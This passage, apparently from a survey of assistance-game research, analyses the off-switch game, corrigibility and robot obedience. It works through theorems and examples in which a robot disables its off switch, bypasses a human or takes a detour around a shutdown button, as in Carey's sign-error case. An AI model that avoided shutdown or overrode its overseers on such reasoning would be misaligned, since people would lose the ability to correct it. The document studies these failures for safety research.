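where *r̂*₁ and *r̂*₂ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If clip 1 is ahead by one point, the person should choose it 73% of the time, and if it is ahead by three points, 95%. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, because people sometimes slip even when the choice is obvious. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the system to maximise the predicted reward.

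People typically took three to five seconds to answer. Between 30 minutes and five hours of their time was enough for the system to learn most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games that the team tried. Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip took about an hour of time from a person who only needed to be able to recognise one.

In one short paragraph, Christiano and colleagues wrote that their method could be seen as a specific instance of CIRL in which the human may only state preferences. The method resembles CIRL in that its formula for H's answers is the same kind of noisy choice rule that Fisac and colleagues used, but it leaves out much of the game. H does nothing in the task except compare clips, and R acts as if its current estimate of the reward were correct, so it has no reason to try something just to learn what H wants. A separate procedure chose which clips to show,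 favouring pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagreed. Christiano and colleagues called this procedure a crude approximation and found that it made some tasks harder to learn.

Leike and colleagues (2018) gave a fuller judgement a year later in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling*, a research plan for extending reward modeling to harder tasks. They credited CIRL with two insights that also motivated their work: an agent can pursue a reward function it can't see, and a central difficulty is finding efficient ways for people to communicate what they want.

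Researchers also made two criticisms of CIRL. The first was that it replaces the problem of specifying a reward function with that of specifying a prior, the probabilities the robot initially assigns to possible reward functions. That is true, but a prior leaves more room for error, because evidence can correct it if it gives the right reward function a small probability, though not if it leaves that function out.

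Their other, more serious criticism is that an optimal solution prescribes how H should behave, which designers can't do. If H could really observe θ, an efficient solution might be for H to transmit it to R at the start, which would reduce the problem to ordinary reinforcement learning. People can't do this because they don't fully know their own preferences. In the cooking experiments, Malik and colleagues had to rule out this shortcut by assumption, so they barred H from naming the recipe to imitate people's difficulty in saying what they want. But an H who knows the recipe and may not say it differs from a person who isn't sure what to cook.

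### Who used the papers, and for what

A citation count would not show the differences among these uses. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled a database of AI safety research in 2020, warned that citations at best measure how much people discuss a paper and are a poor measure of its importance.

Researchers used CIRL in very different ways. Fisac and colleagues and Malik and colleagues solved CIRL games, and both groups included researchers who had written the original paper. Christiano and colleagues cited it to place their own method within a wider framework, and Leike and colleagues discussed it as an alternative to their plan. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, from universities in Sweden and Australia, redid the off-switch paper's analysis under weaker assumptions. The same year, Smitha Milli and colleagues at Berkeley asked when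 a robot should obey at all.

Few others tried to solve the games. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) found only a handful of earlier experiments, typically with ten or fewer possible goals, small grid worlds and unrealistic tasks such as collecting lemons. They wrote that researchers had largely dismissed assistance games such as CIRL for complex settings because the calculations seemed intractable and the robot needed an accurate model of how people behave.

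### How far the computational obstacle has fallen

Laidlaw and colleagues, a Berkeley group that again included Russell and Dragan, made progress on both problems. In their game, which has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, a person builds a house in a world based on Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan.

The researchers first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant had to learn to guess the person's plan and act on its guesses at the same time, and because most early guesses were wrong, it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates the two tasks by extending AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess by searching through possible moves. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each location, another predicts what the person will do next, and the search uses both predictions to choose an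 action.

Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions and made a human model that combined imitation of those people with planning. The simulated human needed 245 building actions alone and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built about a quarter of the house. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper saved only four actions. In a study with real people, participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero could also learn from corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

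That is a much larger problem than the one with four recipes. But the human model stays fixed while the assistant trains, so AssistanceZero finds R's best response to a given H and doesn't address how the two might adapt to each other. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare it with a full version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which descends from Christiano and colleagues' method and had become standard for training chatbots. They thought RLHF would be hard to apply because a person can't easily judge a single step to the left or right in isolation.

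Two papers from July 2026 studied the two-sided game again. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games in which R can become certain of H's goal after a single action, so a short calculation solves the game. Exact solutions remain intractable outside this class. The paper's block-building example shows how R can fail when it expects H to be an expert. If H wants shape A, the next block has to go at the side, but if H wants shape B, it can go at the side or on top. If R initially gives shape A a probability *b*, seeing H put a block at the side raises that probability only to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is 0.3, the new probability is 0.46, so R still builds shape B, and H has no move that would stop it. R can avoid this mistake if it expects H to teach it.

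Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied how H and R can agree on a code. In their version, H and R play many short rounds, H's preferences can change between rounds, and R sees H's action and the reward but never the preferences. They gave efficient learning algorithms for both players whose average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which few complexity theorists expect.

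Agreeing on a code in advance doesn't raise that limit, but it speeds up learning. Halving the guaranteed bound on the average shortfall takes roughly 16 times as many rounds without a code and about four times as many with one. R can use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, but H has to follow a prescribed one, which Leike and colleagues had said designers could not arrange.

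## The off-switch game's theorem and the scrutiny of its assumptions

H and R can agree on a code much more easily in *The Off-Switch Game*, where H can only let R go ahead or switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the game to find out when R would leave its off switch enabled.

### The rules

R is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel room. The action is worth *U* to H, and *U* is negative if H would be better off without it. H knows *U* but can't write down the utility function behind it. R knows only how probable each value of *U* is.

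R moves first. It can act at once, bypassing H, for example by disabling the switch. It can propose an action to H and wait for an answer. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

| R's choice | H would let R proceed | H would switch R off |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | *U* | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

In the off-switch game, the robot R aims to maximize expected value for the human H. Asking H and disabling the switch carry no penalty, and the game ends after one round. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, as an abstract model of many more complicated situations.

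R's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of the better alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) · *U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}

Here π(*U*) is the probability that H lets R proceed when the action is worth *U*. If Δ is positive, R waits. If Δ is negative, R bypasses H or switches itself off, whichever it expects to be better.

A robot in an ordinary Markov decision process can replace an uncertain reward with its average, because it will never learn more about the reward. The off switch changes this, since H's decision to press it is evidence about *U*.

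### Why R waits for a rational human

Suppose H is rational, and so lets R proceed if *U* is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Theorem 1 then takes four steps to prove:

1. If *U* is positive, waiting yields *U*, which is as good as acting and better than switching off.
2. If *U* is negative, waiting yields 0, which is as good as switching off and better than acting.
3. Waiting is therefore never the worse choice, whatever *U* turns out to be, so its expected value can't be lower than that of either alternative. Δ is at least 0.
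4. If R thinks that *U* could be positive and could be negative, waiting beats each alternative in some cases and loses to neither in any. Δ is then greater than 0.

Δ is the smaller of two amounts, the average gain from the good cases, which R would miss by switching itself off, and the average loss from the bad cases, which R would suffer by acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this reasoning "exactly analogous" to a theorem about the value of information. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gave the version that I. J. Good proved in 1967. Someone who maximises expected utility never expects to do worse by learning something for free before choosing. All the original options remain open, so the person can ignore the information, and sometimes it will point to a better option. In the off-switch game, R learns from H's answer whether *U* is positive or negative.

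### A worked example

Suppose that R assigns probability 0.7 to *U* = +10 and 0.3 to *U* = −10. Acting is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If R waits, a rational H lets it act when *U* is +10 and switches it off when *U* is −10. Waiting is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average, and Δ = 7 − 4 = 3.

R has no reason to switch itself off either, even if it is pessimistic. With the two probabilities reversed, acting would be worth −4 and waiting would be worth 3. R would then propose an action that it expects H to reject, since asking carries no penalty and H might approve.

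Now suppose that H gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. H lets a good action through with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 10 × *e* = 7 − 10*e*

R stops deferring once *e* exceeds 0.3, where waiting is worth only 4. That threshold is also the probability that R would be wrong acting alone. Whenever a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, R defers only while it expects H to make fewer mistakes than it would. In that case, a robot that is 99% sure an action is good will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time.

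At *e* = 0.5, H blocks half of all actions at random, regardless of *U*, so waiting is worth 2, half of what acting is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a random press of the off switch to a lightning strike. If H only interrupts at random, waiting can never be worth more than the better of the other two options. At best R is indifferent, as Soares and colleagues' corrected agent was.

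A robot that is certain of *U* has nothing to learn by waiting. If it knows that *U* is +10, waiting for a rational H is worth 10, the same as acting, so Δ is 0. If H errs at all, waiting is worth only 10(1 − *e*), and R does better to act. The paper's Corollary 1 states that waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain only if H is perfectly rational. The formula in the proof has its two cases swapped, but the conclusion is correct. A conventional robot, which takes a fixed objective for granted, therefore has a reason to disable its switch as soon as it expects any human error.

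### Human error in the original paper

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not use a constant error rate. Their H is noisily rational, and lets R proceed with probability

π(*U*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*U*/β))

This is the same kind of choice rule that Fisac and colleagues used, except that a larger β means more errors rather than fewer. If β is 5, H wrongly blocks an action worth 10 about 12% of the time, and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. In the worked example, where *U* is always +10 or −10, R keeps deferring until β reaches about 11.8.

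They also assumed that R's belief about *U* follows a normal distribution, the bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Theorem 2 then gives

Δ = σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| · Pr(*C*)

π′ is the slope of π, meaning how much more willing H becomes to let R proceed as *U* rises. *C* stands for a correction, in which H overrules what R would have done on its own.

The derivation uses a known property of the normal distribution:

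E[*U* · π(*U*)] = μ · E[π(*U*)] + σ² · E[π′(*U*)]

The left side is the value of waiting. If μ is positive, R's best alternative is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves σ² · E[π′(*U*)] − μ · (1 − E[π(*U*)]), where 1 − E[π(*U*)] is the probability that H presses the switch. The case where μ is negative works the same way.

The subtracted term, |μ| · Pr(*C*), is what R would lose if corrections were just as frequent but random. The other term is what R gains because H's answers depend on *U*. It grows with R's uncertainty and shrinks as H becomes noisier. If μ is 0, the subtracted term is 0, so waiting is optimal however noisy H is.

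Δ shrinks quickly as R becomes less uncertain. If H is perfectly rational and μ is 4, Δ is about 1.58 when σ is 8, about 0.33 when σ is 4, and about 0.02 when σ is 2. In the last case, a constant error rate of half a percent would make Δ negative.

The paper's example of a robot that should not defer is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler would be unlikely to understand a fault in its driving or respond sensibly. Showing the toddler "a big red off switch" would be irresponsible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added that the argument would clearly not apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the toddler's limited reasoning. But the robot relies on its own estimate of a person's reasoning, so a car that badly underestimated an adult passenger's reasoning would ignore that passenger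 too.

### The cost of too much doubt

If uncertainty makes R defer, a designer might want to make R as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who programs R for an unknown customer. The designer knows how *U* varies among customers, for instance from market research, and R gets a noisy estimate of *U* from its own customer. The designer can keep R uncertain by programming it to treat this estimate as less reliable than it is.

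Making R more uncertain did raise Δ, but customers got the most value when R was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted. When the designer added uncertainty beyond that, customers got less value, and the loss was greater when R had more actions to choose from.

The number of actions matters because R has to decide what to propose. An assistant that disregards its hints about a customer's taste will suggest one of 20 hotels more or less at random and wait for an answer, which will usually be no. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. Designers therefore can't get a robot to defer just by adding doubt, and a robot with good evidence about *U* should have a weak incentive to wait.

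They also noted a limit of the model, which assumes that R can learn about *U* only from H's answer. If R had another source, it might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as one of three conditions for deference. The other two are that R's uncertainty is well calibrated and that R regards H's interventions as rational enough to be informative.

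### Treating human error as chance

In 2017, Wängberg and colleagues, whose work grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, objected that the analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because game theory is about rational players and an H who makes mistakes is not rational. They also thought that normal distributions and noisily rational choice were often unnatural assumptions.

Wängberg and colleagues treated H as rational and modelled H's errors as chance. Game theorists often model uncertainty about a game's rules by adding a player called Nature, who picks the rules at random before the others move. Here, Nature first picks *U* and then picks whether H is a type that maximises the true utility or an "anti-rational" type that maximises its negative. Since H has only two options, an H who makes the wrong choice behaves like a rational player who wants the opposite. An H who errs 10%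 of the time is therefore equivalent to a player who is always rational but has a 10% chance of being the anti-rational type.

Only the sign of *U* matters for H's choice, so there are four situations, in which the action is good or bad and H is rational or anti-rational. The two players want the same thing when H is rational, but whatever one gains the other loses when H is anti-rational, which is why Wängberg and colleagues treated the game as non-cooperative.

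R needs just five numbers to choose its best option:

- *p*, the probability that the action is good
- *g*, the average value of a good action
- *l*, the average loss from a bad one
- *r*₊, the probability that H answers correctly if the action is good
- *r*₋, the probability that H answers correctly if it is bad

Acting is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*. Waiting is worth

*p* · *r*₊ · *g* − (1 − *p*) · (1 − *r*₋) · *l*

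This follows the paper's proof. The printed theorem has *r*₋ where it should have 1 − *r*₋, and the corollary comparing acting with waiting omits a term, which would mean that R never prefers to act. With the worked example's numbers, the corrected formula again gives 7 − 10*e*.

Of H's two kinds of error, only blocking good actions can, on its own, give a robot that leans towards acting a reason to bypass H. In the worked example, if H blocks every bad action but also a share *b* of the good ones, waiting is worth 7(1 − *b*), so R bypasses H once *b* exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. If H instead approves every good action but also a share *c* of the bad ones, waiting is worth 7 − 3*c*, which never falls below the 4 that R gets by acting.

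The objection about special distributions applies to Theorem 2 but not to Theorem 1, which holds for any belief about *U*. The original definition of Δ already allowed for any pattern of human error. Modelling H as a rational player of random type doesn't change what R should do. Wängberg and colleagues dropped the bell curve and the noisy choice rule. This left Theorem 1 unchanged and replaced Theorem 2 with a simpler and more general calculation. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) reduces the game further, to the probabilities that the action is the better choice and that H is rational.

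### Learning from comparisons, and paying to ask

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found it counterintuitive that a human would minimise utility. They also objected that R never learns H's preferences in Wängberg and colleagues' model. In their own version, H first sends R a set of comparisons between options. For example, H might say which of two risotto recipes with different amounts of butter tastes better. R estimates H's utility function from the comparisons and then decides whether to go ahead with a new recipe, keep the old one or ask H. H makes mistakes mostly when two options are almost equally good.

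They proved again that R never has a reason to bypass a rational H. If H makes mistakes, waiting is optimal only if R is uncertain, and even then it may not be. They then ran 1,000 simulations in which R received 30 noisy comparisons. R never deferred when it kept only its single best estimate of the utility function, as an ordinary neural network would. Three other methods also tracked the estimate's uncertainty and made similar decisions to one another, though some were much cruder, which suggests that even a rough measure of uncertainty is far better for deference than none.

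Benavoli and colleagues also dropped the assumption that R can ask H without losing any utility. If answering takes H's time or attention, R should ask only when the answer adds more utility than asking loses. In the worked example with a rational H, R would stop asking if this loss exceeded 3. A robot that is certain of *U* gains nothing from an answer, so any loss makes it bypass H, even if H never errs. The theorem then holds only in a weaker form, in which R defers if Δ is larger than the loss.

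### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

In the original game, H knows everything relevant that R knows, and also knows *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued that even a robot that perfectly understands H's utility function should have an off switch, because H might know some fact about the world that R doesn't. But a capable robot will often know facts that H doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2025), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, studied what happens when each player sees only part of the situation.

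In their File Deletion Game, H wants to delete some files with R's help. H's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only H knows which. R has a piece of code that works on just one of the two versions, and only R knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. If nobody runs the code, the result is worth 0. Otherwise it is worth:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
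|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If R always waits, H has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so H says no. On version 2.0, running it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on average, so H says yes. The two versions are equally likely, so the policy is worth (0 + 2)/2 = 1 on average.

R can do better by running legacy code without asking H and asking only about modern code. Running legacy code is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1 on average. When R asks, H can infer that the code is modern, so H refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, which is worth (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 on average. The overall average is 1.75, which Garber and colleagues proved is the best the two can do. R therefore bypasses a perfectly rational human half the time, although both want the same thing and R is uncertain about the outcome.

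If R could first tell H which type of code it has, H could make every decision correctly. The pair would run the code only in the two cases where it works, and would average (3 + 5)/4 = 2. This fits a general result of the paper that always waiting is optimal if R has no relevant information that H lacks, or can pass all such information on to H. R never needs to wait for H if H has nothing to add to what R knows.

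Garber and colleagues showed that R can defer less when H is better informed. In a variant of the game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, R always waits if H can see only the first digit of the version number. If H can see the full number, R runs one of the two types of code without asking. The average result rises from 1 to 4/3, because H's extra knowledge makes a new division of labour possible, and R has to bypass H for part of it. Letting R send H more messages can also make R defer less. In the full version of the paper, they constructed games in which R goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when it can send one more message.

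R bypasses H only when that gives H a better result on average, so in one sense none of this is a failure. But Garber and colleagues pointed out that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything H cares about. A robot that evades its switch to maximise an incomplete measure could do real harm. Their results also describe the best possible play and leave open how often such situations arise outside constructed examples. The theorem therefore needs a condition on knowledge as well as rationality. R can always defer to a rational human who knows, or can learn from R, everything relevant that R knows.

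### Neth's two objections

Neth, a philosopher, questioned whether a real AI system would reason in the way that the theorem requires.

R may not value learning. Good's theorem assumes that R maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case, or one that doesn't assign exact probabilities when it has little evidence. Decision theorists have shown that agents of both kinds sometimes turn down free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, for example, may turn it down because the evidence could be misleading.

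Even a robot that maximises expected utility may doubt that it will update correctly, because exact updating by Bayes' rule is computationally intractable in general and any physical machine can malfunction. According to Neth, if there is any chance of a faulty update, there is some situation in which the robot does best to refuse free information.

These points are sound as criticisms of the analogy with Good's theorem, but they barely weaken Theorem 1 itself. In the original game, H's decision takes effect without any further choice by R. The four-step proof shows that waiting for a rational H is at least as good as the alternatives for every value of *U*, so even a very cautious robot should wait, and R doesn't need to update its beliefs to benefit. Neth acknowledged in a footnote that refusing to learn becomes a problem only if R makes the final choice after hearing from H.

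Neth also objects that R may not be certain to learn H's actual preferences. Neth illustrates this by adapting an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which R considers booking an expensive hotel for H. In Russell's version, the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If R waits, H approves 60% of the time, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so waiting is worth 18.

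Neth made R more confident by moving the range to between −10 and 90. Booking at once is now worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so R still waits, but only just. Then suppose that H's answer has a small probability ε of being the opposite of what H really prefers. R might mishear, or H might be lying, perhaps even to himself or herself. Waiting is now worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

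If ε is more than about 1.2%, R books the hotel without asking. A sufficiently confident robot will do the same however small ε is.

The example also shows how deferring to H differs from learning from H. If R could listen to H and still make its own choice, listening would never lower its expected payoff. But if ε is 2%, R would book the room even after hearing a no. The no would have only about a 16% chance of being mistaken, but obeying a mistaken no forgoes 45 on average, while ignoring a genuine one loses only 5. Deferring to H's decision is worth about 39.7, while listening and then choosing is worth 40, the same as acting without listening. R would therefore lose nothing by hearing H's opinion, but H would have no control over what R does.

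Mathematically, a misleading answer has the same effect as the human error that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already studied, and they had claimed a positive incentive only if H is "not too irrational". Neth's stronger point is that the designer still has to get R's prior right. The game was meant to spare designers from writing down the correct reward function, but once H's answers can mislead, R's willingness to defer depends on its prior over human preferences, and a correct prior may be just as hard to write down. Leike and colleagues reported a similar complaint about CIRL in general. R may be right to overrule H occasionally if its prior is sensible, but a strange prior could lead it to overrule H when it matters most.

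Neth considered the reply that such cases might be very rare. One could be enough if the action is irreversible, such as a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, another of Russell's examples. Neth also saw no good reason to think such cases are rare, since people often send misleading signals about what they want. That is plausible, but how often R would refuse to wait also depends on how confident R is and what is at stake.

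The objection most damages the hope of proving that R will defer. Researchers can prove this under strong assumptions, but real systems may not meet them, and little can be proved under weaker assumptions that cover more systems. Theorem 1 still holds when H's answers never mislead. Otherwise, the strength of R's incentive to defer depends on how confident R is and how reliable it takes H to be.

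### Deference without uncertainty

In response, some researchers no longer rely on uncertainty to produce deference. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), gave R five separate objectives in a strict order of priority. Deferring to H and keeping the switch available come first, followed by truthfulness and avoiding large side effects. The task comes last, so no reward from it can outweigh deference. Nayebi proved that this makes R corrigible in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game. Thornley proposed giving R incomplete preferences that leave it neutral about how long it keeps running.

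If deference has a fixed priority, R's deference no longer depends on its confidence or its opinion of H, but its payoff is lower. In the File Deletion Game, a robot that always waits and can't tell H which code it has earns 1, while the best policy earns 1.75.

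## What happens when the robot's model of the human is wrong

A robot that always defers to the human gives up some value, and a robot that weighs the human's opinion against its own needs an accurate model of the human. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Smitha Milli and three of the four researchers behind the off-switch game, including Hadfield-Menell, studied what happens when that model is wrong.

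In their model, H orders R to take a particular action at each step, and R decides whether to obey. Unlike in the off-switch game, R always makes the final decision. R knows which features of an action might matter to H, such as a car's speed, but not how much weight H gives each one. It infers the weights from H's orders.

Milli and colleagues measured a robot's obedience, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, which is the extra reward it earns on average compared with a robot that always obeys. As in the off-switch paper, a self-driving car could rightly ignore a child, but they thought it should give way to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow.

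If R's model is correct, its best policy is to calculate the average weights given all the orders so far and take the action that scores highest on them. In every round, this does at least as well on average as obeying, because obeying is one of R's options. When R obeys, it gets the same reward as an obedient robot, so any advantage must come from disobeying. Milli and colleagues proved that the best robot obeys every order only if H is perfectly rational.

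As the robot learns the weights, it becomes less obedient, until it follows only the orders that are best for the human. An error-prone human eventually gains more from such a robot but has to wait longer, because bad orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

### Missing features

All this changes if R's model leaves out something that H cares about. Suppose a passenger can take a winding road, which takes 20 minutes and has ten bends, or a straight one, which takes 25 minutes. The passenger gets carsick and dislikes each bend as much as an extra minute of travel. The winding road is therefore as bad as a 30-minute trip without bends, so the passenger orders the car to take the straight one. If the car's model includes only travel time, and earlier orders suggest that the passenger likes short trips, the car will treat this order as a mistake and take the winding road. This leaves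 the passenger worse off by the equivalent of five extra minutes of travel.

Extra features have the opposite effect. If the car also tracks bends, scenery and the number of petrol stations, it can explain a surprising order in more ways, so it needs more evidence before it overrules one.

Milli and colleagues found both effects in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to H. H was noisily rational, and R estimated the feature weights by maximum likelihood, choosing those that made H's orders so far most probable. When R's model included irrelevant features, R obeyed more than it did with the correct model, and it still reached the largest possible advantage in the end. When the model lacked relevant features, R obeyed too little, and its advantage could become negative, meaning H would have been better off with a robot that always obeyed.

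The maximum-likelihood robot is also safer in some ways than the theoretically best one. It follows H's first order as long as some set of weights would make that order the best choice. If it misjudges how error-prone H is, its ranking of actions doesn't change, because the mistake multiplies all its estimated weights by the same number. The same mistake can lead the theoretically best robot astray, because it uses H's error rate to decide how far H's orders should outweigh its prior.

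Milli and colleagues used this to detect missing features. R obeys its first ten orders without question and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed had that been the only order it ever received. A robot with the right features should find that it nearly always would have. If R would have obeyed much less often than that, it treats its model as wrong and obeys from then on. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

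*Should Robots be Obedient?* ends by advising designers to aim eventually for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but to make sure in the meantime that robots err on the side of obedience. It also recommends giving R too many features rather than too few. The evidence is narrow, since the simulated H made only the kind of random errors that R expected, and the rewards really were weighted sums of features. The researchers acknowledged that real people are not noisily rational.

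### A sign error

Ryan Carey, an assistant research fellow at MIRI, replied to the off-switch paper in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which MIRI announced on August 31, 2017. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) extends Milli and colleagues' model to allow for a programming error in the reward function itself.

The robot chooses between a safe action, always worth 1, and a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that leads the robot to believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. The robot doesn't know that such an error is possible.

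| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, according to a faulty R | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

A faulty R takes the risky action whatever H orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. In 5% of games R is faulty and θ is 1, and H loses 50 points. That alone contributes −2.5 to the average result. Even if H gives the best possible orders and a working R follows them, the game is worth

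0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

H would do better not to play.

Carey then added a shutdown button, which H can press after R starts towards the risky action but before it does any harm. Shutting down is worth 0. If R decides for itself whether to respond, the button changes nothing, because a faulty R compares 0 with 2 or 54 and carries on.

If the designers instead hard-code R to shut down when told to, H can always order the safe action first, then order a shutdown if R heads for the risky one. A working R earns 1 and a faulty R earns 0, so the average is 0.9. H can raise the average to 1.45 by asking for the risky action when θ is 0 and ordering a shutdown only when θ is 1.

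The hard-coded button stops working if R can take a route that avoids it. A faulty R expects H to want the risky action, but knows that H occasionally gives a wrong order and might press the button by accident. R loses nothing by taking the detour, so it does, and the game again has a negative value for H.

In the conference version of *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) tried two repairs for this problem, both of which change R's reward for shutting down. In the first, shutdown earns R 100 points. A faulty R then goes to the button and shuts down, but so does a working one, and H gets nothing from either. The second is a simple form of utility indifference, in which R earns as much for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. If the detour around the button costs R 0.01 points, R doesn't take it, and the button works. If the detour gains R 0.01 points,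 perhaps because R can use the button's parts for something else, R avoids the button and the 50-point loss returns. Between them, these games violate all four requirements for corrigibility that Soares and colleagues had listed.

### What the example proves

None of this contradicts the off-switch theorem. In that game's terms, a faulty R is sure that its action is good and unsure only whether it is worth 2 or 54, so any chance of human error gives it a reason not to wait. Carey argued that the theorem assumes R's beliefs about H's reward are correct, while people want a shutdown button mainly for cases where an assumption like that has failed.

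The faulty R would have avoided the disaster if it had given a small probability to the correct sign. Suppose that probability was 1%, and that H picks an order at random 1% of the time. Before H gives an order, R puts the chance that the risky action is disastrous at 0.5%. An order to take the safe action raises that chance to 50%, because H would normally give it only when facing a disaster. The risky action is then worth about −11 on average, so R obeys.

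But the designers would have to anticipate the error to include it. A flipped sign is easy to think of, and Carey argued that a wrong prior or discount rate could do similar damage. To be corrigible in this way, R would have to be "uncertain about all things that could possibly matter", and reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is computationally intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which would also have to be free of serious mistakes.

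Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' test for missing features. Suppose the robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action, and always performs the bad one when the robot acts for itself. If the human keeps choosing the good action, the robot will predict those choices perfectly and pass the test, then do the wrong thing for ever. It will never shut down again if shutting down is the good action.

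Nayebi later proved a more general result of this kind. It covers robots that simply maximise expected reward when shutdown earns 0 and some states that people consider catastrophic earn a positive reward. Such a robot can also tamper with its own reward, and in general it won't be corrigible. Carey's faulty robot meets the condition on rewards because it assigns 54 points to an outcome worth −50 to H.

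### A small part that has to work

Carey concluded that the button should depend on as little of the system as possible. Some part has to work, or no button could, but that part could be a shutdown module small and simple enough for engineers to verify its code rigorously. Carey set three conditions for it, which should hold even if the reward function, the prior or the list of available actions is wrong:

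1. The module can override whatever the rest of the system is doing.
2. The system has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.
3. The system has some small incentive to keep the module.

The hard-coded robot meets the first condition, and the games with a detour show why the other two are harder to meet. An engineer can verify that the module stops R on command, but R's incentives come from a reward function and beliefs that may contain the error. Carey didn't present a design that meets all three conditions, but wrote that it seems "quite feasible" to describe one within the CIRL framework.

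Nayebi attempts something similar by using five separate objectives and ranking deference above the task. According to Nayebi, the guarantees extend to games with many steps. In such a system, a sign error in the task reward could not outweigh deference, but an error in the deference objective could still undermine it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had not claimed to have solved this problem in the off-switch paper. In their conclusion, they said they planned to study the effects of model misspecification and games of more than one step. They also suggested looking for robot policies that work well with a whole class of human policies, so that R wouldn't depend on one exact model of H. The paper with Milli, which came out before Carey's, was a start on this problem, which stayed open. Dragan (2024) was still giving talks on it, in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*,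 after moving to Google DeepMind to work on AI safety.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described a debate in which Milli and colleagues treated the behaviour of these uncertain robots as a feature and Carey treated it as a bug. Their practical advice was closer than that suggests, because Milli and colleagues valued disobedience only in a robot with a good model and wanted today's robots to lean towards obedience. They differed mainly over the safeguard, which Milli and colleagues put in the robot's learning, through richer models and a test for errors, and Carey wanted outside it.

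*Human Control* (2023) later proved that a CIRL robot shuts down when it should if four conditions hold: its observations reveal H's values, it can carry out the shutdown, H never requests an unnecessary shutdown, and it knows everything H has observed. If one of them fails, the robot might still shut down when it should, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

### Learning from imperfect people

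A robot can misread people who don't behave as it expects, even if its code has no bugs. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans described how IRL can go wrong if its model is wrong about what a person can do, knows, or is planning. For example, if a robot assumes that a person knew a café's opening hours, it may infer that someone who walked there after closing time wanted a walk. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to write a paper and leaves it until the last day. A program that assumed she was rational apart from random errors became very confident after six days that she didn't care about the paper. Another program, which allowed for her giving too much weight to the present, never became confident that she didn't care.

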